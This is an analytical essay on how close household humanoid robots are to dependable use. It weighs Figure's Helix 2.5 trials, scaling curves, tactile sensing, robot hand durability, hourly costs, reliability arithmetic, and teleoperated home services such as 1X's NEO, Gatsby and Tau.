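The robot made 140 attempts at each of three chores. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) gives the rules:

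- **Tidying a living room.** The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with up to a minute for each toy.
- **Folding towels.** It had to fold each towel so that the four corners came within an inch of each other, with up to three minutes for each towel.
- **Making a bed.** It had to bring the pillows and both corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed and smooth the duvet, with up to a minute for each pillow and each side.

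An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore without a person stepping in for safety. Figure set the scoring rules beforehand and had the attempts judged blind.

It also ran a comparison. Two models had the same design and the same chore-specific training, but one started from random weights and the other had first trained on Index. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, copies the counts from Figure's chart:

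| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Beds | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the total without Index, but 35 of 420 is 8.3%.

The difference is far too large to be luck, and because Figure changed only the pretraining, the videos of people must have caused it. That is good evidence against the assumption that only robot recordings are useful for training. The model was also pretrained only on Index, whereas Helix 02 had started from a vision-language network, so for these chores, at least, a robot didn't need to start with knowledge from the internet.

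The improvement looks more dramatic when measured by full-task success than by success at single movements. Suppose there were 14 toys and the robot's chance with each was independent of the others. A 5% chance of collecting them all would then mean about an 81% chance per toy, and a 40% chance would mean about 94%. Raising the chance of a fully tidy room to 95% would require about 99.6% per toy, so the robot would have to cut its failure rate per toy by a factor of about 17.

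Also, "zero-shot" here means only that the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. Figure had trained it on all three chores elsewhere, with a separate version of the model for each. The test therefore does not show whether a robot can do a chore it has never practised, which was the weak point of the policies in RoboCasa365.

Figure says that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of Index, according to Tencent Technology's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The company means this to show that the model wasn't just trained heavily on those chores. But at October's rate, 1.90% of a single day's uploads would be more than 900 hours, compared with the BEHAVIOR Challenge's 20 hours for a whole chore. A better test would use a chore that hardly appears in Index, such as bleeding a radiator.

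A company could then prepare a robot for a chore once and sell it to many households. Tencent Technology reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much chore-specific data, matched the success rate of Helix 02, which had trained where it was tested. Zhidongxi's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务* (2026) notes that the robot in Figure's video still took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

All of this comes from Figure. Gulf News notes that nobody has independently peer-reviewed the results, and the company chose the chores, the region and the rules. It did release about four hours of video, and the rules were stricter than most companies set themselves. According to Market Business News, Figure also says it has not solved general humanoid robotics.

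### What the scaling curves predict

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's error falls as developers add data, computing power or size. For data, a common form is

L(D) = L₀ + A × D^(−α)

where L is the error, D is the amount of data, L₀ is the error that no amount of data would remove, and A and α are numbers fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error above L₀. Developers of language models used such curves to justify spending enormous sums on larger models, because they could estimate the benefit beforehand. Robot companies would like to do the same.

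Figure trained four models on increasing amounts of data from Index, with the last model getting eight times as much as the first. It kept model size and later training the same. The error in predicting the robot's next movements fell smoothly with each doubling of the data. Before training the model with the most data, the company used the other three to predict its error. Tencent Technology reports that the prediction was off by 0.54% of the total change in error across the four models.

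This supports the optimists' view that more data will keep helping. In late 2025 the robotics company Generalist reported a curve like Figure's for models trained on recordings of real objects being handled. The models' error also fell predictably as the data grew.

Figure's curve covers only three doublings of data, though, and curves of this shape flatten. If each doubling removes 10% of the remaining removable error, eight times as much data removes 27% of the original amount. Removing half takes about 100 times as much data, which Figure's planned expansion would just about provide.

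The curves also predict errors in movement, not failures at chores. Fox describes Figure's result as performance improving with more data, but the company has published success rates for only two cases, no Index and the full pretraining, which are too few to estimate how much data would give 95%. There is some reason to expect lower prediction error to mean fewer failures at chores, because in other experiments, with more than 20,000 hours of video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, models with lower prediction error also did better on real robots. But a modest gain in precision could make a robot much more useful on long chores, or hardly help if its failures come from rare situations that the data still lacks.

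### Practice in simulation

Simulators could avoid the shortage altogether. A simulated robot can practise the same movement thousands of times in seconds without damaging any hardware, and the program records every force.

Training in simulation already works for balance and walking. Figure used more than 200,000 simulated environments at once to train the controller that keeps its robots upright. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the company says this controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

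Handling objects is harder to simulate. Whether a gripper can hold a glass depends on exactly where the edges touch, how the fingertips deform and how rough the surface is at a microscopic scale. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass. A simulation can therefore look realistic and still teach the robot the wrong movement.

Even movements that transfer well can be brittle. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. The Hindustan Times explains that the robot is like a gymnast doing a well-practised routine in a blindfold. It performs the routine impressively but falls over if a kerb or a small child is in the way. A robot's ability to do a backflip is therefore weak evidence that it can cross a living room with a tray.

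Engineers can teach a robot to cope with kerbs by adding them to the simulator at random heights and in random places, but they have to think of each hazard first. A *world model* is an attempt to avoid this by drawing the hazards from recordings. It learns from the recordings to generate an interactive video of a scene, in which the robot can act and see what would happen. Waymo and Wayve already train self-driving cars this way.

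World models predict poorly in situations their training data doesn't cover. If that data includes no jar of jam breaking on a tiled floor, the model's prediction of how the jam spreads will only be a guess. World models may help companies get much more practice out of each recording, but somebody still has to record the unusual events. In the near term, simulation can therefore reduce the number of recordings needed, probably by a large factor for walking and a smaller one for dexterous work.

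### Robots that collect data as they work

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots that already do commercial work. Their work pays for the recordings, the recordings improve the robots, and the improved robots can take on more work. He calls this a data flywheel. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. That is many times the largest dataset he cites in his editorial, although it covers only packages. Waymo's taxis collect data in the same way.

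The difficulty is getting the first robots good enough to employ. Goldberg would do this with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, in which programmers split a job into parts and use geometry and physics to write a procedure for each. They can test and repair each part separately, and use learned parts where those work better. Ambi's machines combine the two approaches, and he has heard that Waymo's cars do too. He accepts that purely learned systems will eventually win, but argues that engineering will get robots working, and so collecting data, much sooner.

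Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, also expects a flywheel, but in a 2025 interview he put much more weight on general learned models to start it. He argued that companies should release robots that use these models once the robots can do a limited range of useful things, with people correcting them. The corrections would then become training data and widen that range. Each man's view fits the company he helped to found, but they agree on more than the debate suggests, since both want robots out of the laboratory as early as possible.

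For warehouses, Goldberg has the better evidence, since his examples are fleets that already earn money. His case is weaker for homes. He recommends starting with jobs where the objects vary but the task and the surroundings don't, then moving to adjacent skills. Ambi, for example, went from sorting packages to stacking them. In a home, the objects, tasks and surroundings all vary, and it is hard to see a similar series of small steps from handling packages to making a bed.

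Goldberg also seems to have underestimated how fast learned policies would improve. In a UC Berkeley News interview that The Robot Report carried in September 2025, he said that no robot could change a light bulb. Ten months later, a Google DeepMind model could usually unscrew a bulb, and it managed to screw one in on about a third of its attempts. A one-third success rate is poor for a product, so the result doesn't refute his argument about data, but it is evidence against using the size of the data gap to predict how long progress will take.

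Levine's approach depends on households accepting robots that often fail, and perhaps a remote operator who takes over when they do. A robot that tidies the toys completely in 40% of attempts would produce many corrections if someone were willing to make them. Few such robots are in ordinary use so far. The research firm Counterpoint, cited by the Hindustan Times, found that over 60% of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or data collection.

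If all of Goldberg's 877 million hours must come from robots' own work, a fleet of 100,000 robots recording 10 hours a day would take about 2.4 years. To finish by the end of 2031, the whole fleet would have to be running by the summer of 2029. Figure's results suggest that videos of people can replace a good part of those hours, which would allow a smaller fleet or a later start.

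## Hands, touch, bodies and their cost

More recordings help a robot only if its body can carry out what the robot learns from them. The fourth premise of the argument for a near date is that robots that people can build now or soon are good enough for housework. If that is true, better software would be enough, and companies can update software in weeks. Otherwise, the date also depends on better fingers, skin and batteries, which engineers have to build and test until they wear out.

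### What a hand has to do

Drying a wine glass takes several abilities at once. One hand has to grip the stem firmly without snapping it, and tighten if the wet glass starts to slip. The other has to press a cloth gently and steadily against the inside. The fingers holding the glass also have to turn it without putting it down, which roboticists call in-hand manipulation.

Most robot hands are still grippers with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. A gripper can handle plenty of housework, but to change its hold on a key it usually has to put the key down and pick it up again. Jointed fingers can turn the key without putting it down, but they have many more parts that can break. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots, writes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that nobody has made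 jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

Two recent hands are meant to change that. 1X announced one in July for its home robot, NEO. It has 25 degrees of freedom, 22 in the fingers and palm and three at the wrist, according to the company's *NEO’s Hands* (2026). The other is the SharpaWave, which Google DeepMind used for its light bulb tests. Its touch specifications come from RoboticsTomorrow's *AI Robotmaker Sharpa Reaches Key Milestone With Mass Production* (2025), its strength and price from Humanoid.Guide's *SharpaWave*, and its intended lifetime from heise online. Nearly all the robot figures below are manufacturers' claims, and the human figures for joints and strength are rough.

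| | Human hand | NEO hand | SharpaWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom, without the wrist | About 21, on a common count | 22 | 22 |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors, 1,000 of them at each fingertip | Pressure, location and sideways force | Over 1,000 sensing points per fingertip |
| Fingertip force | Roughly 50 to 80 newtons in a pinch | Up to 45 newtons | Over 20 newtons |
| Durability | Decades, with healing | Millions of test cycles | Designed for over a million grips |

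The best robot hands have as many joints as human hands. The Hindustan Times reports that they match or surpass human dexterity, but Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says they can't match human sensitivity. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch, or notice a small difference in temperature between two objects.

"Dexterity" here means what the mechanism could do, whether or not a robot manages it in practice. Google DeepMind's robot, for example, had SharpaWave hands but usually failed to screw in a light bulb.

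The fingertip figures for touch aren't quite comparable, even though they look equal. Humans have four types of receptors for light touch. Some respond to steady pressure and others to changes, including the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. In addition, about 12,000 of the 17,000 receptors are outside the fingertips, where many robot hands sense little or nothing.

1X tries to get some of this information from the joints. In many robot hands, the motor turns 100 or 200 times for each turn of the joint, and friction in the gears absorbs a light push on the finger before it reaches the motor. NEO's motors sit in the forearm and pull tendons at ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1. At these lower ratios, a push on the finger also moves the motor, so the robot can estimate how hard the push was.

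1X says that with these hands, data is the only remaining limit on what NEO can do, and that NEO can now perform virtually any manual task. The company gives examples such as zipping a jacket and pouring tea, but no success rates. Vargas (2026) replies in *Home robots can already walk* that impressive hardware still needs reliable autonomy.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks thinks that companies are collecting the wrong data. He starts from three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, engineers first put the data into a suitable form, although people often describe these systems as learning everything from raw data. Engineers split speech into short frames and frequency bands, kept neighbouring pixels together, and broke text into common word parts. They could do this because people had spent decades, or millennia in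 the case of writing, working out how to record and transmit sounds, pictures and words.

We have no comparable standard way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to someone else. Human dexterity depends heavily on touch, so Brooks concludes that a robot can't learn dexterity from videos of people, which don't record touch. He names Figure and Tesla as companies making the mistake of trying this.

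His most vivid evidence comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes about four times as long.

But she does light the match, so the experiment is mostly evidence about speed. When a reader asked whether a slow robot could still be useful, Brooks replied that he wasn't arguing about speed, and that current approaches won't learn the tasks at all. The experiment also tests someone who has just lost a sense she has relied on all her life, whereas a robot could learn without touch from the start.

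Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that someone without touch can't find the right object in a bag by feel. His answer is a fair objection to the claim that robots will do all manual work, but it matters less for housework, where a robot can usually tip the bag out and look.

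Teleoperation is a more direct test because a human brain controls the robot's body. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that operators generally can't feel what the robot touches, have little control over individual fingers and work to a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. Robots still learn to fold towels from the operators' demonstrations. Holson says this is possible because folding needs only pinching, pulling and looking.

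Figure's results fit this explanation. Its Index videos contain no touch data, yet pretraining on them made its robot much better at chores in unfamiliar homes. But the three chores involved towels, toys and bedding, which rarely break and don't require a precise grip. So Brooks could still be right about objects like wine glasses, even if he is wrong about laundry.

### What touch added in T-Rex

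In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a robot with two SharpaWave hands on tasks for which touch should matter, such as moving an egg, separating one plastic cup from a stack and opening a padlock. They trained its policy first on 22,889 hours of video of people, then on 100 hours of teleoperated work with touch readings, and finally on about 100 demonstrations of each task.

Like π0, T-Rex turns random numbers into a chunk of movements in ten steps. The first six use the cameras and the instruction. The last four also use touch, and the robot repeats them four times during each chunk, with new touch readings. When a glass is slipping, the robot needs to correct its movements without waiting for the slower vision network. If it makes 30 movements a second, as in its recordings, touch lets it do so about every 0.13 seconds.

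Across 12 tasks, with 16 attempts at each, T-Rex averaged 65%. The best competing system, EgoScale, a vision-only policy, averaged 35%. These figures include partial credit, although Niu and colleagues call them success rates. On the light bulb task, for example, a robot could score 40% without getting the bulb into the thread. T-Rex scored 35% on that task, so it may hardly ever have screwed a bulb in.

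The rise from 35% to 65% doesn't measure the effect of touch alone, because T-Rex also had a different design and 100 extra hours of robot data. The researchers isolated the effect of touch on six of the tasks by removing the touch inputs from their own system. The table also includes EgoScale's average on those six tasks.

| System | Average partial credit, six tasks |
|---|---|
| EgoScale | 36% |
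| T-Rex without touch | 42% |
| T-Rex | 65% |
| T-Rex without pretraining on human video | 34% |

Touch therefore accounts for about four-fifths of T-Rex's lead over EgoScale on these tasks. Scores on all six tasks fell without touch, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. The score for drawing one card from a sleeve dropped from 70% to 34%, but the score for turning a page dropped only from 96% to 76%.

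Brooks is right that touch matters for delicate work. But in the last row, removing the human video lowered performance by 31 points, more than removing touch did. The robot learned a great deal from that video, which contained no touch data, and a comparatively small amount of touch data could then refine what it had learned. Niu and colleagues collected the touch data in ten weeks, so the lack of an internet-sized collection of touch recordings may be less of an obstacle than Brooks suggests.

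Adding sensors isn't enough by itself. When the researchers fed force readings directly into π0.5, its average over the 12 tasks fell from 17% to 6%. *Human-Centric Transferable Tactile Pre-Training for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also reports that, on nine tasks using several kinds of hand and sensor, a policy pretrained with touch beat various others, including π0.5 with touch added.

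One T-Rex task requires touch. The robot picks up a face-down mahjong tile, feels which of three patterns it has, and puts it in the matching box. A robot that guessed the box but did everything else perfectly would average about 40%. EgoScale scored 36% and T-Rex 65%.

The other tasks are less clear-cut. The operators who demonstrated them wore gloves that tracked their fingers, and the paper describes no way for them to feel what the robot touched. If they worked by sight alone, good enough software could do the same on that hardware. Touch may help a policy make up for lacking a person's judgement, and if so, better software would partly reduce the need for touch.

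T-Rex still dropped keys and squeezed out too much toothpaste. Niu and colleagues attribute some of the remaining difficulty to hardware, including sensors that distort or drift out of calibration and palms that lack dense sensing. Companies would have to fix these problems in a hand that can also withstand washing dishes. 1X says its hands are waterproof and can wash themselves.

### Batteries, heat and wear

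NEO runs for four hours on a charge, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026). A larger battery would add weight, and carrying that weight would use some of the extra energy. Four hours is a serious limit for a factory shift, but it is probably enough for most homes because a household robot can recharge between chores.

Heat limits how long a robot can exert itself. An electric motor uses current even to hold a weight still, and the current heats the motor. Honda says its latest robot hand can exert 50 newtons at the fingertip for up to 150 seconds. That is plenty for opening a jar, but a hand working at that limit would have to stop to cool down while carrying heavy shopping from the car.

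Wear has more effect on the date, since a robot that breaks every few months isn't dependable, however clever it is. If a robot gripped something every ten seconds for two hours a day, a hand that lasts a million grips would wear out in about 3.8 years. Honda's hand has completed 450,000 test cycles, equivalent to about 20 months of that use, but only 24,000 of them involved lifting a 5-kilogram weight. Grease, grit and hot water could shorten a hand's life considerably.

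Engineers can speed up such tests by running many hands day and night, so testing four years of use takes less than four years. But each redesign must be retested, and a test rig can't reproduce everything that happens in a kitchen with children.

### Falling, and being strong near people

Brooks explains that current humanoid robots have stiff legs and stay upright by putting a lot of energy into correcting each stumble. If the correction fails, the legs may still be moving fast when they hit something. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size humanoid while it walks, which would be hard to do in most kitchens.

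Small humanoids can make larger ones seem safer than they are. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its weight goes up eightfold, and Brooks says the energy involved does too. For a simple fall, the factor is closer to sixteen, because the heavier robot also falls twice as far.

Robots don't have to grow in proportion, however. NEO is 168 centimetres tall but weighs only 30 kilograms, according to iFixit. If its weight is centred halfway up, toppling over releases about 250 joules, roughly as much as dropping a 25-kilogram sack from one metre. That is much less than a robot as heavy as an adult would release, but still dangerous for a toddler.

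Wheels avoid much of the problem, and Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have them. A wheeled robot can't climb ordinary stairs, so a family in a two-storey house would need a second robot or would have to carry the laundry upstairs themselves. Near-term forecasts are therefore easier to defend for flats than for houses with stairs.

Strength creates a similar trade-off. NEO's advertised lifting capacity is about 70 kilograms, and a machine that strong could hurt someone even without falling. Hands that yield when pushed, like 1X's, reduce the risk of injuring a trapped finger, but they don't help if the robot carries a pan of boiling water into someone's path. A maker can also limit speed and force around people, but the robot then works more slowly and can do fewer chores. Helping an elderly person out of a bath requires both strength and close contact, and is likely to come much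 later than folding towels.

### Cheaper robots, but few doing chores

One of Righetti's first humanoids cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s. He says an equivalent from a large Chinese manufacturer now costs about $50,000. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, one such manufacturer, fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025.

Other figures roughly confirm the 2025 price. The Standard's *Chinese humanoid robot maker Unitree prices IPO at 61 billion yuan valuation* gives humanoid sales of 867.8 million yuan that year, and Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports more than 5,500 shipped, which works out to just under 158,000 yuan each.

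An average price can fall because a company sells more of its cheaper models. Most of Unitree's shipments are of the G1, a small humanoid, so the price of a robot big enough to reach a kitchen shelf has probably fallen by less than 72%.

Good hands can also cost more than the rest of the robot. Humanoid.Guide lists the SharpaWave hand at $50,000, while 1X charges $20,000 for a whole NEO with two hands. 1X makes its own hands and says it can produce 10,000 this year, enough for 5,000 robots. If it can do so without losing money on each robot, hands don't have to keep household robots expensive.

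Sales of humanoid robots are growing quickly, but little of that growth comes from housework. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year. At least 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, which leaves at most a few per cent for everything else, including homes.

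Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, appears to disagree. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports the firm's estimate of 19,100 robots, more than 70% of them for industrial and commercial use. The two firms may classify robots differently, since a company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial customer. Neither firm identifies a significant household market.

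These sales can still bring a home robot closer, because makers of motors and sensors gain experience whatever the robots are used for. The sales provide less evidence about durability in homes. According to The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing*, Unitree's prospectus lists endurance, safety and reliable operation in unstructured environments among the unsolved problems. American households may not get the lowest prices, because recent US rules generally block the sale of new foreign-made models.

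### What an hour of robot work costs

The purchase price matters less than how much work the robot does before it wears out. The cost of replacing one hour of a person's work is roughly

C = k × (P/L + M) / H

where P is the robot's price, L its lifetime in years, M the yearly cost of repairs, H the hours it works each year, and k the number of hours it needs for a job that takes a person one hour. Electricity is cheap enough to ignore.

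We assume that a $20,000 robot costs $2,000 a year to repair and takes three times as long as a person. We have no long-term records to base these assumptions on, because no such robot has been in homes long enough.

| Lifetime | Use per day | Cost per robot hour | Cost per hour of a person's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 hours | $4.11 | $12.33 |
| 3 years | 2 hours | $11.87 | $35.62 |
| 2 years | 1 hour | $32.88 | $98.63 |

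In the middle case, the robot costs about as much as a human cleaner in an expensive city, and in the best case it costs far less. 1X also offers NEO for $500 a month, or $8.22 per robot hour at two hours of use a day. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, already charges $60 an hour to clean homes with a humanoid.

Expensive hands make the calculation much less favourable. A hand that lasts a million grips works for about 2,800 hours at one grip every ten seconds. If it costs $50,000 to replace, the replacement cost is $18 an hour for each hand, excluding the cost of the robot.

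Human help could cost more than the hardware. If a remote operator earning $20 an hour had to watch the robot constantly, the cost in the middle case would rise to about $96 for the work a person does in an hour. Halving the price of the robot would then save only about 14%, while software that let one operator watch ten robots would save more than half.

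## From a successful trial to dependable work in a home

The number of robots one operator can watch depends on how often the robots fail. The fifth premise of the argument for a near date is that practice and engineering will make failures rare enough for a household.

A single success is weak evidence that a robot is dependable, even if the company filmed its first and only attempt. A robot that succeeds once in 20 tries has a 5% chance of succeeding on the first, so one success rules out only very unreliable robots. As a rule of thumb, after n attempts without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. Showing that a robot fails less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 successes in a row. Figure's tests in unfamiliar homes had 140 attempts per chore, too few to show 99% reliability at any one chore even if every attempt had succeeded.

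### How small errors add up

Suppose clearing the table and loading the dishwasher takes 20 steps, and the robot gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of finishing the whole chore is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

To finish 95% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step about 99.7% of the time (0.95^(1/20)). Its failure rate per step would have to fall from 3 in 100 to about 1 in 400, a difference that someone watching a single step would hardly notice.

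Retries are an easier way to get there. Suppose the robot notices each failure and gets one more try, with the same 97% chance of success. A step now fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time. The chance of finishing the chore rises to 0.9991²⁰, or about 98%, even though the robot's movements are no better. This is the main reason to think reliability could come quickly, since a clumsy robot that checks its work can be more reliable than a more skilful one that doesn't.

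But the robot can't retry after dropping a glass on a stone floor, or after washing a white shirt with a red sock. If a quarter of its failures are of this kind, one retry per step raises its success rate to only 85%, and unlimited retries would raise it to 86%. To do better than that, it has to make fewer of these mistakes.

Retries also don't help when the robot doesn't detect a failure. If all its mistakes are repairable but it misses one in five, it finishes the task about 87% of the time. A second try also often fails for the same reason as the first, because the policy receives nearly the same image and outputs nearly the same movement. The robot making pour-over coffee had this problem, and simply retrying rarely helped.

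### Thirty chores a week

A family might give a robot 30 chores a week, counting each load of laundry or made bed as one chore. The table shows how often the robot would fail. The last column uses an illustrative assumption that one failure in 50 breaks something or hurts someone.

| Full-task success | Failures per week | Time between harmful failures |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 13.2 | 4 weeks |
| 95% | 1.5 | 8 months |
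| 99% | 0.3 | 3 years |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 32 years |

Helix 2.5's 56% success rate would mean about 13 failures a week. At 99%, the family would see a failure about once every three weeks. Adults also fail at chores, for example by leaving wet laundry in the machine overnight, so matching them doesn't require a perfect record.

A robot that succeeds at 56% of chores could still be useful if its failures were harmless. If each chore takes a person 15 minutes, 30 chores a week take 7.5 hours. Redoing the 13 failed ones from scratch would take about 3.3 hours, and glancing at the result of every chore might take another hour. The family would save around three hours a week. But they would save no time if someone had to watch the robot to prevent harm, so the rate of harmful failures matters more than the overall failure rate.

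Factory results give some idea of what a company can achieve on one task. The Swiss robotics company Embodied AI (2026) says in a press release that its two-armed machine reached 98% reliability at handling cables for an electronics manufacturer, whose target was 90%. At 98% reliability, a household would see a failure about every 12 days.

Embodied AI's newer robot starts each job under a human operator and typically takes over within a month. The operator then remains available to handle anything new. A factory robot can repeat the same job thousands of times in a month. In a household that irons once a week, it would have only four ironing sessions to learn from, so a home robot must learn most of its work from other people's homes.

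### What NEO does alone

1X began taking orders for NEO in October 2025. According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), customers booked 10,000, a full year's production, in five days. SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, notes that a booking required only a refundable $200 deposit.

1X promised in April 2026 that some customers would get their NEO robots that year and others later. At the time, robots from its California factory were going first to its own staff, who were testing them at home. By early December, no reliable report of a delivery to a paying customer seems to have appeared. Headlines that NEO "ships" in 2026 mostly repeat the plan, so it's unclear whether US deliveries have begun. Customers in other countries must wait until at least 2027.

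At launch, 1X claimed that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights from the first day, according to The Robot Report. Those tasks fall short of everyday competence, and owners will not be able to have it cook at first because 1X has blocked cooking entirely. In May, OODA Loop's *1X NEO* relayed a report that the company had not specified which functions would work autonomously at launch.

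In a January press release, 1X made the much larger claim that its software lets the NEO robot turn any prompt into new actions, even without earlier examples. The robot generates a short video of the task being done, then converts it into movements. In the company's demonstrations, it irons a shirt and scrubs a plate. SMARTmania reports that pouring is still difficult and that the model takes 12 seconds to compute five seconds of movement. If the robot can't plan while it moves, every five seconds of movement takes 17 seconds, not counting any time lost to mistakes.

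For jobs that NEO can't do, 1X offers Expert Mode, which is teleoperation by one of its US employees. It works like this:

1. The owner books a session, for instance to prepare for a dinner party.
2. At the agreed time, the owner lets the expert in with a voice command or on a phone.
3. The expert puts on a virtual reality headset, sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, and steers the robot through the job. Lights where its ears would be change colour for as long as the expert is connected.
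4. Unless the owner has opted out, 1X uses the recording to train NEO, which should then need less help with similar work.

Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere with a headset. They can mark rooms as off limits, though NEO then can't clean them. 1X promises to blur people in the pictures, but the expert will still see objects such as dirty dishes and letters.

Booked sessions suit work that the owner knows in advance will be too hard for the robot. They are less suited to a robot that unexpectedly gets stuck while holding a wet pan, because someone has to be available to help at once. 1X would have to pay people to be on standby.

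Reporters have seen much less autonomy than the videos suggest. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a technology podcast, reports that an operator controlled NEO remotely throughout a demonstration for Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal. SMARTmania describes an early press test, probably the same demonstration, in which NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, took two minutes to fold each garment, and nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

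Most people can fold a shirt in well under 30 seconds, so NEO was at least four times slower. A human was making the decisions, so the delay came from the robot's body, the controls or the operator's caution. Autonomous software alone would not have made the robot as fast as a person. The test predates the new hands that 1X announced in July, so the robots it delivers may be quicker.

1X has been open about its use of remote operators. Tesla was less open when its Optimus robots served drinks to guests in October 2024. People were controlling part of the robots' work remotely, and Elon Musk did not mention this on stage. *First humanoid home robot* (Touretzky, 2025) describes 1X's use of operators as an interim strategy until the company has enough data for real autonomy. Levine recommends a similar approach, and both depend on how much data will be enough, which is not yet known.

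### Trials in Wuhan and San Francisco

The Chinese company GigaAI is running a trial of 100 household robots in Wuhan, and reports describe the robots as slow. A family might not mind slow laundry, but a slow robot can do fewer chores in a day.

A trial of this size could show how often the robots fail, which a video can't. If each of the 100 robots attempted 30 chores a week, one week's 3,000 attempts would be enough to measure a failure rate of 5% to within about one percentage point. GigaAI would have to count every attempt, including those in which a person stepped in.

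Serious accidents are much harder to measure. By the same 3/n rule, showing that a robot injures someone less than once in a million chores would take about 3 million chores without an injury. The Wuhan robots would need 19 years at that pace. A fleet of 10,000 would need ten weeks, but a company would have to put 10,000 robots into homes before it knew how safe they were.

People in San Francisco can already book a robot to clean their apartments. *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (Hart, 2026) reports that a start-up called Gatsby launched the service on 14 May 2026. Gatsby provides the booking app and the service around robots made by other companies. Customers pay $150 per visit, whatever the size of the apartment.

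Fox News' *Humanoid robot cleans first US apartment* gives Gatsby's account of its cleaning robots. The company says that they do dishes, surfaces, floors, beds and laundry in visits of about three hours. In one visit, a single robot worked from 8:42 to 11:47 a.m. with nobody from the company in the apartment. Gatsby says that the robot cleaned the apartment "on its own", which here means only that no cleaner was physically there, since the company also says that routine work is autonomous while people handle harder tasks by teleoperation.

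Comparing Gatsby's speed with a person's is hard without knowing the size of the apartment and how clean it was afterwards. The flat fee doesn't reflect speed either, because a customer pays the same whether the robot takes two hours or five.

Tau Robotics, the other San Francisco service, relies more openly on people. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reported in July that the company had opened its service to selected applicants at $30 an hour. *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (Song, 2026) reported that in August Tau had eight robots and made one-hour visits. An operator and an AI system jointly controlled each robot, and Tau used the footage for training.

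Maxam (2026) reports in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* that the service was still a pilot in December. Tau usually sends two robots by minivan, and a person at a central location operates each one with help from AI. The sometimes quoted price of $60 an hour may cover both robots.

If $30 covers both robots, Tau earns $15 for each hour an operator works, and that has to pay for the operator, the minivan and the robots. Even $30 per robot would leave little after wages. The company is probably selling below cost to get recordings of real homes, much as Asimov does with its discounted human cleaners.

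Like any teleoperated work, Tau's service is better evidence of what the robots' hardware can do than of what they can do autonomously. If each robot needs its own operator, the service takes as much labour as people cleaning by hand, so the key measure is how many robots each operator can handle.

That number depends on how often a robot needs help and how long each intervention lasts. If a robot needs help four times an hour for three minutes each time, it takes up 12 minutes of an operator's time every hour. One operator could then serve at most five robots, and fewer in practice, because two robots will sometimes need help at once. The accounts of NEO, Gatsby and Tau describe who can take over but not how often that happens, which could be once a visit or every minute.

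### Twenty-five years from 98%

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for a machine that performed well in trials long before anyone could rely on it. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose computer did 98% of the steering while they worked the accelerator and brake. Members of the public could first hail a car with nobody at the wheel in October 2020, when Waymo opened its Phoenix service to them.

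The promises in between were much too early. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would have self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the following year. Tesla began paid rides in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Musk has also postponed his household robot. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk now blames the robot's hands, durability and AI for the delay.

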